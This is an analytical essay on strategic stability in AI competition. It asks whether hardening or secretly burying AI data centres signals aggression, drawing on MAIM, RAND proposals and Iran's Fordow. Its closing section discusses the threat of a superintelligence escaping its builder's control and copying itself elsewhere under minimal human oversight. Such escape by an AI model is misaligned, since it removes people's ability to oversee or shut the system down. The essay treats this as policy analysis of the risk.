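The deterrence reading of a hardened AI site already has advocates, although no state is publicly known to have buried a large one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics. They imagine a state that pursues superintelligence at all costs while its rivals demand transparency, offer to negotiate and increasingly interfere with its work. If that state hardens its project anyway, they write, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps".

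Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is more careful than Rubio's about Fordow, because it relies on the rival's refusal to negotiate as well as on the protection of its sites. But it assumes that the rival wants superintelligence whatever the consequences, so hardening confirms only what they already assumed. A state that only wanted its data centers to survive a war might also ignore the demands, especially if the governments making them were already sabotaging its work.

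The argument is also partly circular. Hendrycks and Khoja say one benefit of threats is that an aggressive rival would have to spend heavily on protection and so have less left for research. If the threats are supposed to cause hardening, hardening mainly shows that the rival believed them.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for superintelligence as the real aggression. A state with sole control of a superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. Governments in a spiral usually see their own threats as self-defense. They can still be right about a particular rival, but a rival that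 expects to be dominated can also defend its AI project as self-defense.

### Hardening as a way to prevent an attack

Several RAND researchers think that hardening makes a war over AI less likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is about what could happen as states approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important work at least as well as people. In his chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND worries most about a preventive attack by a state that is falling behind. Such a state is less likely to attack if it expects to fail, so air defenses, concealment, stronger buildings and spare capacity can help prevent war.

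Mueller sees several limits to this. The owner has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can turn to whatever is still exposed, such as a chip factory, a power line or a researcher. Protection also deters an attack only if attempting it has a downside for the attacker. A missile strike on another great power certainly does, but trying to hack a data center may have so little downside that it is worth doing even if it will almost certainly fail.

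Mueller also notes that most ways of protecting an AI industry add little offensive power, so they should not frighten rivals much. That is true of backup generators, but protecting a training hall is less reassuring because rivals worry about the AI that might be trained there. Mueller acknowledges the conflict: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) turn the case for protection into a policy inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. The policy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down. A government that followed it would have less reason to care what a rival had buried, as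 long as it could cope with the results.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another RAND researcher, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry so that nobody could gain much from a surprise attack. He argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War, and that peace lasted because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on keeping first strikes possible.

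Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through many small advances. No state could then suddenly dominate the rest, and a government that discovered a rival's tunnels would have time to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something much faster. Once AI does AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion, a lead of a few months could become one that nobody can close. If they are right, Mazarr's advice would help protect the kind of project that other states have most reason to stop. Studying how fast AI is likely to advance would probably help a policymaker more than studying photographs of a tunnel.

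Hardening can also serve a bid for dominance. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, describes a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky but note that it "retains the option of decisive US victory". RAND's researchers recommend some of the same measures to keep the peace, so a Chinese analyst who saw American data centers being moved underground could not tell which aim Washington had.

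*Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, recommends that the U.S. government treat AI data centers as critical infrastructure, set minimum standards for their physical security and allow more of them so that there is spare capacity. Americans who interpret similar measures in China as a sign of aggression would have to explain why such measures don't signal aggression when the United States adopts them.

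### Agreements not to fortify

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an agreement against fortification. Rivals could verify at least part of it, because a large buried site is hard to hide, though a small one might escape notice.

Hendrycks and Khoja's precedent for an agreement not to fortify AI sites, the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, is imperfect. By limiting their defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union stayed exposed to retaliation, so neither had much to gain from striking first. An agreement not to fortify AI sites would leave both rivals exposed to the first strike itself. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a project as soon as it became an imminent threat, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear program. Each government would then have to trust its rival to judge correctly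 when a project had reached that point.

Other enemies make the agreement harder to accept. After Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, the IRGC published a target list of dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies, according to Balents (2026) in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*. No American government is likely to promise China that it will leave such sites undefended. A workable agreement would probably have to allow drone interceptors and blast walls but ban burying the halls where the largest models are trained.

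Even a government that wanted to keep its AI industry vulnerable might struggle to do so. Mueller points out that the American industry is very large, has many spare parts and belongs mainly to private companies. He adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to prevent bad behavior.

A defender of MAIM suggested in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that states could agree to concentrate their computing power and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. Disclosure would tell an attacker little new about the location of large sites that satellites can already see, and it would address the main worry, which is what happens inside them. But refusing either kind of agreement would not prove that a government is aggressive, since a government that expects to be attacked has the most to lose from staying exposed.

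### How little a rival can see

An observer has to know what a rival is protecting before responding to hardening. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can find out in time. They can use spies and satellites to count chips and data centers, but the count may be a poor measure of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms.

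Arnold thinks this could lead to mistakes in either direction. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and conclude that China was close to superintelligence. Or it might overlook a powerful new model design until it was too late. Each government also knows that its rival could make the first of these mistakes, and may decide to attack before the rival does.

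Burial would make both mistakes more likely, because it would hide how many chips a site holds and make people wonder what else was hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause a premature attack, but they blame the race for superintelligence and say the danger would exist without MAIM. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and intervene. But a data center looks the same from outside whether people or AI systems are doing the research, so rivals would need spies or inspectors to notice.

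### A theory about a building site near Beijing

The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that China was building a military complex about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. It covers at least 1,500 acres, and the authorities have banned drones and photography there, according to AsiaNews (2025). NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon* reported that construction began in mid-2024 and that satellite images showed deep holes.

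American intelligence officials thought the Beijing complex would be a wartime command center with bunkers for China's leaders. A former official thought its size and partly buried design suggested that it would replace the old command post in the Western Hills, according to *Beijing Military City*, a forum thread that reproduces parts of the report. The evidence for underground halls was tentative. Renny Babiarz, a former government imagery analyst, described "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways", according to 99.7 WTN's *US Intel* (2025).

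Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also conceal an enormous data center. It has plenty of room, a command center would explain the guards, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. Webster said he had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but added that a Chinese government with a covert program would try to conceal such evidence.

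With that addition, nothing can count against the theory, because it predicts that no chips will be found. The digging isn't evidence for the theory, since a command center would have the same holes, guards and photography ban with or without a data center underneath. Someone who thought beforehand that one such complex in 50 hides an AI project should still think so after looking at the images.

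The size of the site is also weaker evidence than Webster implies. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a million H100-equivalents would need only about 50 acres of floor space. They would also use about a gigawatt of electricity around the clock, far more than a command bunker should need. An analyst who took Webster's idea seriously should therefore look for big substations, heavy power lines and unusually warm water in the lake, which would be better evidence than more holes.

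### What carries over from Iran

The signs that help distinguish fear from aggression in Iran's case are harder to use for AI.

| Sign | Iran | A rival with AI sites |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of digging | Two decades of attacks, threats and one long agreement to compare | No large buried site, so no earlier pace to compare |
| Choice of what to bury | Centrifuges and missiles, which have different uses | Chips that can serve civilian and military users alike |
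| Inspection | Iran had agreed to admit inspectors | No state has a general duty to admit them |
| Demands after a concession | Iran asked for guarantees, and for relief for the IRGC | No AI agreement that could show how the rival responds |

The lack of a treaty matters most for inspection. When Iran concealed Fordow or kept inspectors out after June 2025, other governments could point to commitments it had made. No treaty bars a state from developing advanced AI, so a government that builds an AI site secretly may break no promise, and one that turns inspectors away is behaving like most other governments. Refusal would be much better evidence of a state's intentions if it had previously agreed to inspections.

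Even a peaceful state would have good reasons to refuse inspections. In another chapter of the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need to examine algorithms, training data and plans for using them. This could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a reactor revealed little about a country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

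One of their historical examples suggests that burial could sometimes help outsiders. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos and left the space rockets on the surface, so observers could easily tell them apart. If a state buried its military AI systems and kept its commercial ones above ground, its rivals would know where to look, but they would still have to guess what the military systems were for.

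Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Attacking a rival's AI sites could therefore do the attacker far more harm than attacking Natanz, so a government should be much surer of the rival's aims before ordering such an attack.

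Waiting may be less dangerous too. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, argues that even AGI probably wouldn't let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. The opponent can keep its weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, and no attacker could test a complete plan in advance. If Fearon is right, a lead in AI would give a state limited ability to coerce another nuclear power. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, and Hendrycks, Khoja and others believe that it could undermine nuclear deterrence.

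Nuclear weapons also give a state somewhat less reason to bury its AI sites, because they already discourage open bombing. They may not deter small or deniable sabotage, but burying a site does little to protect against that. Some suspicion is therefore reasonable if a nuclear power pays to bury a training site, but not much, since nuclear powers routinely build bunkers against each other.

Finally, the threats came before the burial. The MAIM proposal appeared in March 2025. Three months later the United States bombed Iran's buried enrichment plants, and in September Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran. They are private citizens and do not speak for the American government. Still, a Chinese official who had read them could want better protection without being paranoid. The version of the invented 100-state example in which the observer had already made threats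 is therefore the better guide here.

### Theft, known sites and secret burial

Security against theft is almost no evidence of a rival's aims, because any government with valuable models would want strong protection for them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), for example, describes sites designed to protect models from the most capable foreign governments, with strict internal partitions, one-way data links, and mathematical checks that the system works as intended. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, and thinks operators could build them today with proven technology.

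Such security can still leave a rival worse off. MAIM depends on spies being able to follow a project's progress, and a state that is behind may hope to catch up by stealing the leader's models. If it can no longer do either, it has reason to feel less safe even though it has understood the other side correctly. The sensible response is to improve its own security and ask for information in other ways, since punishing the other side for protecting its sites would not make it more open.

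The spiral reading fits a rival that protects its known sites better than the deterrence reading does. Any owner near a conflict has an obvious reason to protect its sites, and they remain visible to everyone. Rivals can still interfere with their software or supply of chips. Even by Hendrycks and Khoja's standard, this protection should not count as confirmation of hostile aims, because the owner has not refused a request for transparency. New threats would give the owner a reason to add more protection.

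That judgment would change if the owner left its commercial data centers exposed, spent enormous sums to protect only its training halls from another great power, and stopped sharing information it used to share. It would then be giving up openness to protect the sites most useful for seeking dominance.

The deterrence reading is strongest when a state secretly buries its capacity to train the largest models and then refuses inspection. As at Fordow, the secrecy is more worrying than the depth. A government that wanted to keep banks and hospitals online would have little use for a hidden training site, and little reason to accept the delays and expense of building one underground. But a frightened government might do the same if it thought any site it declared would be attacked.

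How much the discovery should change an observer's mind therefore depends on what the rival had been promised. Suppose again that the chance of aggressive aims starts at 30 percent, and that firmness is the better policy above 40 percent. An aggressive state would secretly bury a training site and refuse inspection with probability 0.4. A fearful state would do so with probability 0.3 if it expected attacks on declared sites, and with probability 0.1 if it had received a promise it believed.

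| | No believable promise | Believable promise |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive states that hide a site, out of 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Fearful states that hide a site, out of 70 | 21 | 7 |
| Chance that a state hiding a site is aggressive | 12/33, about 0.36 | 12/19, about 0.63 |
| Better policy | Conciliation | Firmness |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a government should make a credible offer early, while its rival is still deciding where to build. If the government discovers a hidden site before making an offer, it can still propose a narrow inspection that counts chips and measures electricity use without examining any models. A fearful state would have fewer reasons to refuse this than a search of its code. If the rival refused anyway, after receiving assurances it had reason to believe, the deterrence reading would be more likely to be right.

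Even then, a firm response should start with exposing the site rather than bombing it. Exposure was enough to end Fordow's usefulness as a secret plant. Other governments could then restrict the supply of chips or threaten something else the state values. A strike could start a nuclear war and, judging by Iran's response to the 2025 strikes, would probably also make later inspections less likely.

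### If the builder cannot control its AI

The builder's intentions may not matter. A frightened government could lose control of a superintelligence as easily as an ambitious one, and that would endanger every other state too. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies should be gravely concerned about an intelligence recursion, because human oversight would be minimal and the resulting AI might obey no one.

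The risk of an AI escaping is a good reason to worry about a peaceful rival's AI project, but not to treat hardening as hostile, since an AI could also escape from an ordinary warehouse. Burial adds to the danger mainly by making the site harder for outsiders to shut down. That might matter if they acted early, but bombing the site would achieve little if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

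The argument also does not show that threats would help. A state does not choose to lose control, so threats can only persuade it to stop the work that might lead to that loss. If it carries on, it may hurry, spread its computers across more sites and spend less time on safety. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition already pushes AI companies and countries to cut corners.

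Let r be the chance that the builder loses control if nobody threatens it, and r′ the higher chance if it continues under threat. Let s be the chance that threats make it stop. Threats reduce the danger only if (1 − s) × r′ is smaller than r.

If threats raise the chance of losing control from 10 to 15 percent, they have to stop the project more than a third of the time to make everyone safer. Pauly found that strong states succeed roughly a third of the time, and a nuclear-armed rival would probably be harder to coerce than most of the targets he studied. With these numbers, threats would do no good on average and might do harm.

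The builder's intentions still matter because they affect how it will react. A confident, ambitious government might stop if it expected to lose more than it could gain. A frightened one would be more likely to hurry, which would make s smaller and r′ larger. Other governments would need to know which kind they faced, even if an uncontrolled AI would do the same damage either way.

If the danger of losing control justifies sabotaging a rival's AI project, it also justifies sabotaging one's own, unless one's own is much safer. A government that attacked its rival's data centers and then continued the same research at home would remove only part of the danger. It would also confirm the rival's belief that the real aim was to win the race.

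The rival has one reason to cooperate that Iran lacked. An Iranian bomb would have threatened Iran's enemies, but an AI that nobody controls would also endanger its builder. Wildeford and Delaney call this a catastrophe in which "everyone loses". Mazarr suggests that the United States and China could start by cooperating on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They could also warn each other about signs that their models were escaping control. A suspicious government might see such a warning as a trick to slow it down, but would be more likely to believe a rival that had already slowed its own work.
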